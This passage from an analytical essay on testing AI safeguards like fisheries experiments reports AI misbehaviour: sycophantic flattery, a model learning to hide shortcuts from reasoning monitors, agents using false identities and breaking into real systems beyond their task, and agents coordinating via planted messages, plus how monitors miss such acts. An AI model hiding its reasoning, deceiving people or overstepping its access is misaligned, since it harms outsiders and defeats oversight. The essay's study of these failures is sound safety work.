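A sceptic could argue that this record counts against adaptive management itself. The method requires long-term funding, candid officials and an energetic leader, and it may be of little use if real agencies seldom have all three. Blaming the agencies is a weak defence, because no other institutions are available to run the experiments.

Walters replies that the failures are weak evidence about what experiments can teach, because most of the planned experiments were never run. The trials that did run partly support him. On the North West Shelf and in the German lakes, managers learned things that they had not learned from years of ordinary practice. Westgate and colleagues also suggest getting around the cost by building experiments into work already under way. In one case, researchers added a replicated comparison to existing timber harvests.

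But this reply resembles the hatchery defence. If supporters blame every failure on a bad institution, no failure can count against the method. Some obstacles also came from the problem itself. To learn whether fishing or the environment causes swings in the Pacific halibut stock, managers would have had to let heavy fishing continue while the stock declined, and Walters agrees that this would have been very costly and risky. Endangered species often have too few populations for a comparison.

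The institutional explanation is therefore right about many cases, but it gives little reason for optimism, because an organisation may not run an experiment even when a value-of-information calculation favours it. Lee thinks that the disputing parties need to agree first on which questions they want answered, and that managers usually started experimenting without this agreement.

### What a company would find easier

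A frontier lab avoids several of these obstacles. Its systems can automatically record requests, refusals and classifier flags, while a fisheries agency may have to charter a ship to get one data point a year. The lab also controls its own product, so it can change a filter for selected customers without negotiating with half a dozen agencies.

This makes a staircase much more practical. A lab could randomly divide its customers into five groups and move one group to a new filter each week. The filter would be the likely cause if false refusals rose in each group just after its own switch, whereas a rise in every group during the same week would more likely come from an outside event or a model update.

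Automatic logs don't solve the problem of monitoring serious misuse, because they don't record what people did with the answers. Finding out requires investigators and help from victims, and a lab may be as reluctant to pay for that as California was to monitor its reserves.

The lab also shares the officials' reasons for avoiding experiments. If it has assured customers and governments that its safeguards are adequate, it may not want to announce that it doesn't know what one of them contributes. Managers probably won't be blamed if they leave a filter alone and an attack gets through that a different setting would have stopped, but they may be blamed if they loosen the filter for a trial and an attack gets through. Central control doesn't help unless somebody with authority is willing to take that risk.

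A lab may face less outside pressure to run experiments than a public agency does. Walters found that the pressure for adaptive management came largely from outside the agencies, through court decisions and legislation. Fishers and conservation groups could see that a stock was declining and demand an explanation. A lab's records are private, so outsiders may not know enough to ask for an experiment or to notice that nobody has run one.

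## What have AI labs learned from changing safeguards so far?

Labs publish some of their records, usually after a change has gone wrong. The accounts from 2025 and 2026 cover an update that made a model flatter its users, a training mistake, a security test that reached real people, and models that labs gave only to selected customers or their own staff. Nobody designed these changes as experiments on safeguards. But labs argue that releasing models is a way to learn about safety, and OpenAI has made that argument at length.

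### Learning by releasing

Iterative deployment means releasing models in steps, each somewhat more capable than the last, and using the experience to make the next one safer. OpenAI did not always describe its work this way. In 2019 it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company then expected a sudden leap from toy systems to world-changing ones, and believed the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need.

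OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It argues that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Real use shows the company how people misuse a model, gives society time to adapt, and guides research on the next set of safeguards. OpenAI still held this view in July 2026, and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) drew the same lesson from an internal model that had misbehaved.

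Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, argued that the caution was justified at the time and fully consistent with iterative deployment. He also objected to the burden of proof in the company's new account, which he thought inclined the company to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That burden of proof is close to the reverse of a strong precautionary principle.

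The argument for iterative deployment also depends on whether experience with one model applies to the next. OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models and training methods are useful but not definitive. If a dangerous ability grows gradually, the lab can learn from minor misuse of one model what to expect from its successor. If the ability appears within a single generation, the release that reveals it may also cause the damage. Searching for a hidden threshold in small steps has the same weakness.

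In Walters and Holling's terms, iterative deployment is mostly passive adaptive management, because labs don't usually choose releases to test competing hypotheses. Each release also tends to change the model, its training and its safeguards at the same time, so if misuse falls, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. An active version would compare two settings of a safeguard on the same new model.

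### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI came closest to this kind of comparison in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company linked this to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

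OpenAI had changed the model's training, not a filter. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In effect, the company had unintentionally weakened a trained safeguard.

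Four kinds of check took place before the launch.

| Check | What it measured | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Problems of general behaviour did not normally block a launch |
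| Hands-on checks | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some testers found it slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the reason |
| Live comparison | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |

The live comparison was an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version while others keep the old one. This change therefore had a comparison group, unlike most of the others in this section. But the test measured the wrong outcome. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then judged it partly by the same measure, so a good score could mean that the answers were better or only that they were more agreeable.

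More users would not have solved this, because a test that recorded only ratings could include millions of conversations and still miss an increase in harmful flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of the old model's conversations contained harmful flattery and 4% of the updated model's did. Reviewers who read a random sample of about 1,100 conversations from each model would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

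OpenAI then had to decide whether to trust the good test results or the vague unease of some of its testers. It launched the model, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the people who had used the model.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users bore the risk, mostly without knowing that anything had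 changed. Restoring the old version could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

Afterwards, the company added sycophancy tests and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let users opt in to try some updates and comment on them before launch.

A planned experiment could have found the sycophancy before any user saw the new version of GPT-4o. Staff could have written prompts that invite flattery, such as a bad business plan or an angry message about a relative, and compared the new version's answers with the old one's. OpenAI had already discussed this risk, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

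The company had also tested each change separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes might have caused the problem in combination. Testing changes one at a time can't show how they interact, so the company would have to compare versions with different combinations to check this. Three changes, each present or absent, make eight versions. Training all eight would be expensive, but such a comparison could show whether the ratings signal was harmful by itself or only alongside the other changes.

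### An accidental penalty at Google

A safeguard can also make a measure misleading by changing the measure itself. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs read this text for signs of cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write that it will alter the test instead of repairing the fault.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

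The penalty had taught the model to leave mentions of shortcuts out of the text that people were monitoring, so counting only the open discussions would have made the penalty seem to work well. Similarly, if a fisheries agency fined crews for every discarded fish they recorded in their logbooks, recorded discards would fall, but the agency wouldn't know whether crews were discarding fewer fish or recording fewer of them.

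Google could compare figures with and without the penalty, although nobody had planned the comparison. The mistake occurred in training, so the immediate risk was to Google's own work. Users could have been exposed later if Google had released a model that hid its shortcuts and had kept trusting its reasoning. Google cites the episode as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

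Researchers at OpenAI had already found a similar effect in a deliberate experiment in 2025, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). They studied a trick in which a model ended its tests early so that it appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught the trick 60% of the time, while one that also read the reasoning caught it 95% of the time. When the researchers penalised a different model for writing about its tricks, it cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned the tricks in its reasoning.

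So a planned experiment had revealed the danger the year before Google's accident. The accident was still informative because it showed a similar effect at another company, which makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to one model.

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody penalises it. In another 2025 experiment that Naru News describes, Anthropic put hints about the answer in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports further research suggesting that safety monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue. A lab that changes a safeguard therefore needs at least one measurement that the change can't easily affect. To detect coding shortcuts, for example, it might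 inspect the finished program as well as the reasoning.

### A security test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately removed two protections in July 2026. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent attempts a hacking exercise such as finding a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Both were common practice in tests of this kind.

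Some agents used the connection to act against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure one of its maintainers, who refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Separate actions |
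|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are some evidence that Mythos 5 was more likely than the others to go beyond its task, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the institute divided the last 44 runs evenly, each of the five models had about nine. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, in about a fifth of its runs, would still have roughly a one in eight chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

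The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The institute had meant to keep the runs separate, but because of this spillover, nine runs can't be counted as nine independent events.

The test compared models and ranges, but the comparison didn't include runs with the classifiers on or without internet access, so the results don't show how much either protection would have helped. They also don't show how much of the conduct came from incorrect instructions, which in some runs gave the agent reason to believe that it couldn't finish the exercise without going beyond its limits. The institute thinks this error may have encouraged the behaviour, but the error doesn't fully explain it, because other agents acted the same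 way with correct instructions.

Members of the public, who had no part in the test, bore the risk. The conduct began on July 25, but the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It noticed the conduct only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then ended every run within an hour.

UK AISI accepted part of the responsibility. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Walters described the same problem in fisheries, where a constant policy becomes riskier because the system around it changes. The episode also counts against a simple version of iterative deployment, since years of uneventful tests had given false reassurance about the next model.

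Anthropic put more emphasis on the model. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined all nine Mythos 5 runs and noted that the safeguards it uses on general-release models had been off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The two accounts are compatible, since weak containment allowed the conduct to reach real people but doesn't explain why the model used deception.

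### Replaying the incident

The institute then ran the kind of experiment that could have come first. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise as a simulation with imitation people and websites, so they could repeat the situation many times and change one detail at a time without endangering anybody.

One hypothesis was that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were part of the exercise. The model often wrote this in its reasoning, but it gave invalid grounds for the belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, as it should have if a sincere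 mistake had been the main cause. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is in a simulation. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Either one would reduce attacks in the simulation, so more replays of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. Researchers would need to vary how realistic the simulation looks while keeping the model the same. If attacks rose as the simulation became more realistic, awareness would be the more likely explanation.

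The institute could not fairly have been expected to foresee this exact incident, which it describes as the first of its kind to appear so clearly. But a sealed copy with imitation websites would have revealed the behaviour without involving the maintainer. The loss of realism would have mattered much less than the risk to people outside, at least for a first run with a more capable model.

UK AISI has since accepted the general point. It paused its riskiest security tests, then announced at the start of October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. By then it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed its tests.

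Other tests have reached the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards used on released versions. Anthropic maintained that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That may well be true, since some of the methods were basic, but nobody ran the exercises with the safeguards on. Anthropic could test the claim by doing so in a sealed copy of the environment.

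These cases also show that a failure can stay hidden for months in records a lab already holds. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases of similar severity. A rule to end a trial at the first confirmed breach would not have ended this one for seven months.

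### Access for selected customers

Labs can also limit how many people use a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the announcement led the White House to reconsider its hands-off approach to AI. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic also restricts the later Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, and offers it there without the classifiers on the related public model, Fable 5. Google also has a trusted access scheme, the Fairwind Program, mentioned in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

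Staged access resembles an experiment with two arms, but vetting makes the arms hard to compare. The invited organisations' good conduct may not indicate what the public would do with the same access. Staged access is better suited to learning about benefits, such as whether defenders find and fix more flaws when no classifier interrupts them.

Even that comparison would need random selection. If more qualified organisations apply than a lab can admit at first, it could draw lots for the first places and compare the early group with those still waiting. The lab would learn more this way without inviting anyone it didn't already trust.

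Invitation-only access protects mainly against malicious customers, not against a model that goes beyond its instructions while working for an honest one. AISI was allowed to switch off the classifiers because it was a trusted testing partner, but the people at risk were still strangers. Anthropic had recognised part of this problem in its risk report on Mythos Preview, which described the model as apparently the best aligned it had released but also more capable of working around restrictions. A model that goes wrong less often than its predecessor may still do more damage when it does.

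Labs can have outsiders test a model before they widen access, but they can also skip this stage. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI may get access later, but only after customers already have the model.

### Use inside the labs

A lab's own staff often use new models before anyone outside does, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version will have. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warned that models at this stage may not have had much safety testing. He thought disabled safeguards might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he didn't attribute any particular one to them.

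Relaxing safeguards inside a lab makes some sense because researchers need to know what a model can do without a filter, and staff are easier to supervise than the public. But the risk can extend beyond the company. During one internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Gioino reports that OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off and that its monitoring failed to flag the agents' activity. Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be part of the test, itself disclosed the attack.

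Another case better supports iterative deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI described limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. It also gave users more control over the model before restoring limited access.

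In this case, real use revealed something the tests had missed, while relatively few people had access and OpenAI could still withdraw it. OpenAI could hardly have planned a test for failures nobody had imagined. An open-ended period of limited use is a reasonable way to find such failures. A formal experiment becomes more useful once the lab knows what to measure.

At that point, though, OpenAI introduced several fixes together and had no comparison group. If unwanted actions became rarer after access returned, the cause could be the training, the monitoring, the extra control for users, or easier tasks that month. OpenAI could have separated some of these effects before restoring access by repeating the failed tasks in a sealed environment with the old and new training, each with monitoring on and off. Testing these four combinations would have shown whether the monitoring still caught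 much once the training had improved, without exposing outside companies to the weaker combinations.

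## What could a live trial of a safeguard measure?

Sealed tests leave out the people whose behaviour a safeguard is meant to change. A live trial includes them. The lab gives real users one of two settings and compares the results. How much it can learn depends mainly on how common the harm is, so it will learn less about serious misuse, which is rare.

### How many conversations a trial needs

Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful under the present filter and that a stricter filter would cut this by 20%. The lab wants an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two filters are really equal. If p₁ and p₂ are the harmful shares in the two arms, each arm needs about this many conversations:

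n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures random variation, and the denominator contains the gap the lab is trying to detect. With p₁ at 0.0001 and p₂ at 0.00008, n is about 3.5 million.

The number of harmful conversations matters, not the total. This trial would collect about 350 harmful conversations in one arm and 280 in the other. If only 1 conversation in a billion is harmful, the lab would need about 350 billion conversations per arm to reach those numbers. A service with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in spring 2025, would need nearly three years to fill both arms, even if every user held ten conversations a week.

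| Outcome | Assumed baseline rate | Conversations per arm to detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 1 in 100 | 35,000 |
| Ordinary misuse | 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million |
| Catastrophic misuse | 1 in a billion | 350 billion |

Large effects are easier to detect. A trial would need only about 470,000 conversations per arm to detect a filter that halved ordinary misuse, but 47 billion to detect even a halving of the rarest harm.

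The differences in the table make a trial more likely to favour looser filters. A lab that tried a narrower safety margin on 35,000 conversations would see the drop in false refusals clearly but expect only three or four harmful conversations in each arm. It could then truthfully report fewer false refusals and no significant difference in misuse, although the trial had almost no chance of finding one.

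To avoid this, the lab can decide beforehand how large an increase in misuse it would accept, and adopt the looser filter only if the trial rules out a larger increase. If the two filters allow the same rate of misuse, the trial needs about 3.9 million conversations per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase.

### When nothing happens

For the worst harms, the most likely result is no events in either arm. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

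A trial of 3.5 million conversations without a catastrophe shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1.2 million. If the lab then gave everyone the filter it tested and handled a billion conversations a month, that bound would still allow more than 850 catastrophes a month. Nobody thinks the true rate is anywhere near that high, but the reasons for doubting it come from outside the trial.

The bound also requires the lab to recognise every event. If it recognises only one in ten, the bound rises to 30/n. The bound also depends on whether n counts customers or conversations. A thousand customers in the narrow-margin arm may hold millions of conversations, but if no customer launches an attack, the lab can conclude only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such customers would.

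Even a very large number of chats doesn't remove these limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats ran without the filters for eleven months. Even if a perfect search of all 133 million found no misuse, the upper bound on the misuse rate would be about 1 in 44 million, still far above 1 in a billion. That bound would also apply only to people like those contractors, who are not a random sample of the public.

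### Measuring something more common

Labs can instead measure a proxy, something that occurs more often than serious harm and that they expect to rise and fall with it. Each of the obvious proxies has a weakness.

| Proxy | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Classifier flags | The count changes with the classifier's threshold, even if users behave the same |
| Successful attacks by hired testers | Testers may differ from real attackers in skill, persistence and aims |
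| Complaints | Honest users complain about refusals, but people who got harmful help don't complain |
| Account bans | A lab bans only the users it catches, so weaker detection means fewer bans |

The thumbs-up ratings in OpenAI's GPT-4o comparison were a proxy too, and they rewarded the behaviour that the company should have been looking for.

Flags and bans are especially unreliable measures of misuse when the lab is testing the classifier that produces them. Suppose each arm receives 1,000 harmful requests. The wide-margin filter flags and blocks 900 of them, and the narrow one 600. If investigators ban one account for every ten correct flags, the wide arm has 90 bans and the narrow arm 60. The narrow arm appears to have a third less misuse, although it let through 400 harmful requests, compared with 100 in the wide arm.

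The lab should therefore measure both arms with the same instrument, which should be independent of the filter under test. It could have people read a random sample of conversations from each arm. But if 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, reviewers would have to read 10,000, on average, to find one harmful case.

Searching in two stages is more practical. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems, a first scan looked for signs of an internet connection, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the roughly 2% of transcripts that the scan flagged. A trial could use the same approach, but reviewers would never see harmful conversations that the first scan missed. If users in one arm learned to phrase their requests in ways the scan missed, that arm would look safer.

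An automatic count also includes false alarms. Suppose the second stage catches every harmful conversation but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, it would produce about ten false alarms for every real case. A 20% fall in misuse would then lower the number of flagged conversations by less than 2%, and the lab would need about 43 million conversations per arm to detect that fall, instead of 3.5 million. People could check the flagged conversations and remove most of the false alarms, but they would have about 7,500 to read in a trial with 3.5 million conversations per arm.

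The result also depends on what the lab counts. If a strict filter refuses an attacker, they may rephrase the request ten times, while an attacker who gets an answer straight away asks once. Counting harmful requests would therefore make the strict filter look worse. Counting the people who obtained a harmful answer comes closer to measuring the harm, although it still leaves out what they did with the answer.

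Counts of false refusals can miss people who have stopped asking. Anthropic says that Fable 5 passes dual-use biology requests, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, to another model, Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for their research. Many of them have presumably gone elsewhere. A short trial of a looser filter among the remaining customers would underestimate the filter's benefit, because it would leave out the people with the most to gain.

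### Attackers who change arms

The sample-size formula assumes that one arm doesn't affect the other. Attackers with several accounts can break this assumption.

Suppose there are 200 attackers, of whom 20% would succeed if everyone had the wide margin and 50% if everyone had the narrow one. Narrowing the margin for everyone would multiply successes by 2.5, from 40 to 100. In the trial, half the attackers hold accounts in both arms. All 100 of them use the narrow arm, and 50 succeed. The other 100 have one account each, with 50 in each arm, so 10 succeed in the wide arm and 25 in the narrow one. The lab counts 10 successes in the wide arm and 75 in the narrow one, and concludes that the narrow margin multiplies misuse by 7.5.

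Sharing methods has the opposite effect. If someone in the narrow arm finds a technique that also works against the wide filter and posts it on a forum, successes rise in both arms and the difference between them shrinks. Both kinds of spillover may occur in the same trial, and the lab can't assume they cancel out.

A strict filter may also send attackers to another company. Misuse of the lab's model would then fall, but the public might be no safer. In the badger trial, researchers could measure the harm that culling caused nearby because they knew which farms lay within two kilometres. A lab doesn't know where its attackers go. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted and says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Such sharing could reveal some of the movement between companies,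 but only for attackers whom somebody has caught.

People also adapt over time. Few attackers would notice a looser filter that 1% of customers had for two weeks, but many might seek it out if it became permanent for everyone. The trial would then underestimate the harm. Engineers with honest requests may also learn to phrase them so that a strict filter lets them through. The first weeks of a trial would then exaggerate the long-run number of false refusals.

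### Assigning organisations together

Companies that run online experiments commonly limit spillover by putting connected users in the same arm. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how Meta used software to find communities in its social network and randomly assigned whole communities to arms. LinkedIn developed a similar method for measuring network effects, and a later version increased the sample size fivefold without making the clusters worse.

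An AI lab can use its existing business customers as clusters, assigning each company to a single arm so that colleagues stay together. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) explains that larger clusters reduce the bias from spillover but leave fewer independent samples, which lowers precision. One cluster containing everybody would remove the bias, but the random error would be about as large as the effect itself.

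A standard formula gives the number of conversations the lab needs, compared with a trial in which every conversation is independent:

multiplier = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per organisation, and ρ measures how much more alike two conversations are when they come from the same organisation. If the lab has 2,000 business customers with 3,500 conversations each, two arms of 1,000 customers would each have 3.5 million conversations. That seems just enough to detect a 20% fall in misuse from a rate of 1 in 10,000.

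But misuse probably isn't spread evenly across organisations. If all of it comes from one organisation in eleven, ρ is about 0.001 and the multiplier is about 4.5. The lab then needs nearly 16 million conversations per arm, from about 4,500 organisations. Collecting more conversations from the original 2,000 would help much less, because the result would still depend on how the few organisations responsible happened to be split between the arms.

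The lab can recover some of the lost precision with data from before the trial. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) combines cluster assignment with a method that predicts each unit's outcome from other information about it, so that the analysis can focus on the variation the prediction didn't explain. This should work well for false refusals, since a company that wrote a lot of security code last month will probably do so again. It should work less well for attackers with new accounts, because the lab has no history to predict their behaviour from.

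Clusters also contain spillover only where the experimenter knows in detail who is connected, as *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) warns. In a test on search data from the travel company Expedia, the paper grouped properties that tended to appear in the same searches. *COSTA* (2026) adds that clustering can be inefficient when important links cross cluster boundaries. It proposes giving strongly connected pairs the same treatment more often, without requiring the whole cluster to receive it.

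Neither method helps much if the links between users are hidden. A lab can see that two engineers share an employer, but two attackers may use different names and payment cards and know each other only from a private forum. Assigning whole organisations therefore works well against spillover between colleagues but does little about spillover between attackers.

Regions are larger clusters, so they might contain more of the spillover, but there are fewer of them, and an attacker can pretend to be in another country. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) shows how to make better use of a few regions by switching each one repeatedly between policies and choosing assignments that balance the results so far. Its main design still assumes that one region doesn't affect another.

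### Alternating the policy for everyone

A lab can give every account the same setting and change it from time to time, so that attackers can't look for an account with looser safeguards than the others at any given moment. Researchers call this a switchback experiment. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes the general method, in which a company assigns its whole market or platform to one policy for a block of time and then to another.

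What users do in one period can still affect another. A person who gets working attack code in a week with loose safeguards can use it in a strict week, which is a carryover effect. Someone who knows the schedule may save a request for the next loose week, which is an anticipation effect. Random block lengths, the subject of *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026), would make such waiting harder. But the experimenter still has to choose between switching often, which balances the two policies over time, and leaving each policy in place long enough for the previous one's effects to fade.

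Long blocks leave very few data points. In a six-week trial with three weeks of loose filters and three of strict ones, there are only 20 possible schedules. If the filters make no difference, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the three worst weeks will be the three loose ones. So even the clearest possible result only just reaches the usual 5% significance level, no matter how many conversations the lab records.

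If the lab also discards the first two days of each week to let carryover from earlier weeks fade, it loses 29% of its data. Two days might be long enough for false refusals, which stop soon after the filter changes, but would be far too short for an attack that takes months to prepare. Statistical tests can show that carryover lasts at least a certain time, but failing to detect it after that doesn't prove that it has ended.

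*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes a design that gains precision by switching many units in a balanced pattern, so that some have each policy at any given time. If a lab used this design, attackers could again look for accounts under the looser policy, which switching everyone together would prevent.

Staggered starts, as in the staircase design for salmon hatcheries, also leave users on different settings for a while. If a lab moves five groups to a new filter one week apart, it can compare the old and new filters for only four weeks, until the last group switches. Longer gaps would give delayed harms more time to appear, but they would also give attackers more time to find the groups with the looser filter.

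### Would the lab notice an arm going wrong?

Every design depends on detection, and so does the stopping rule.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains why the company expects to catch misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, when it uses them internally. A model would probably have to try several times to cause most kinds of reversible harm. Many of those attempts would take place where Anthropic monitors its systems, so the company would probably catch at least one and respond.

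If a share m of the attempts take place in monitored systems, and the monitor catches each of those with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of k attempts is:

1 − (1 − md)ᵏ

If m and d are both one half, the chance is 25% for a single attempt and 94% for ten. But this assumes the attempts are independent. If the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of attack, it will probably miss the tenth attempt for the same reason it missed the first.

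METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

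The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR reports that it removed nothing and that no conclusions changed. METR (2026) had already questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

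The review is about misaligned models, not misuse by customers, but its explanation for the low risk matters for trials of any safeguard. If a model isn't capable enough to do much damage, the arms with strong and weak safeguards will both look safe. The lab might conclude that the stronger safeguard is unnecessary and remove it from the next model, which may be more capable.

Anthropic's security exercises give reason to doubt that the company would notice a problem. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raised this doubt in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, citing how many of the exercises had run with accidental internet access before anyone noticed. Anthropic reviewed past exercises only when events at OpenAI prompted it to. It found the transcripts with the fourth break-in while gathering material to share with METR, so the prospect of outside review helped uncover that case.

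Anthropic has since improved its monitoring. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitoring now covers most internal use of its frontier agents, though the checks happen after the fact. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A trial would need similar controls, because a configuration error could give one arm a weaker filter than the lab intended, and the results would then apply to a different policy from the one the lab meant to test.

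Before a trial starts, a lab could test its monitors by planting harmless imitations of serious misuse in both arms and counting how many they catch. If they caught all of 30 imitations, they might still miss up to about 10% of similar cases, by the rule of three. Real attackers may also use methods that nobody thought to imitate.

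## What can be learned without weakening anyone's protection?

A live trial shows most directly how people respond to a safeguard, but a lab can learn a good deal while keeping every user at least as well protected as before. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly in order of the risk they add.

| Method | Risk it adds | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: a new model or safeguard handles past conversations | None to users, if the lab keeps the data and answers secure | How would it treat requests people have already made? |
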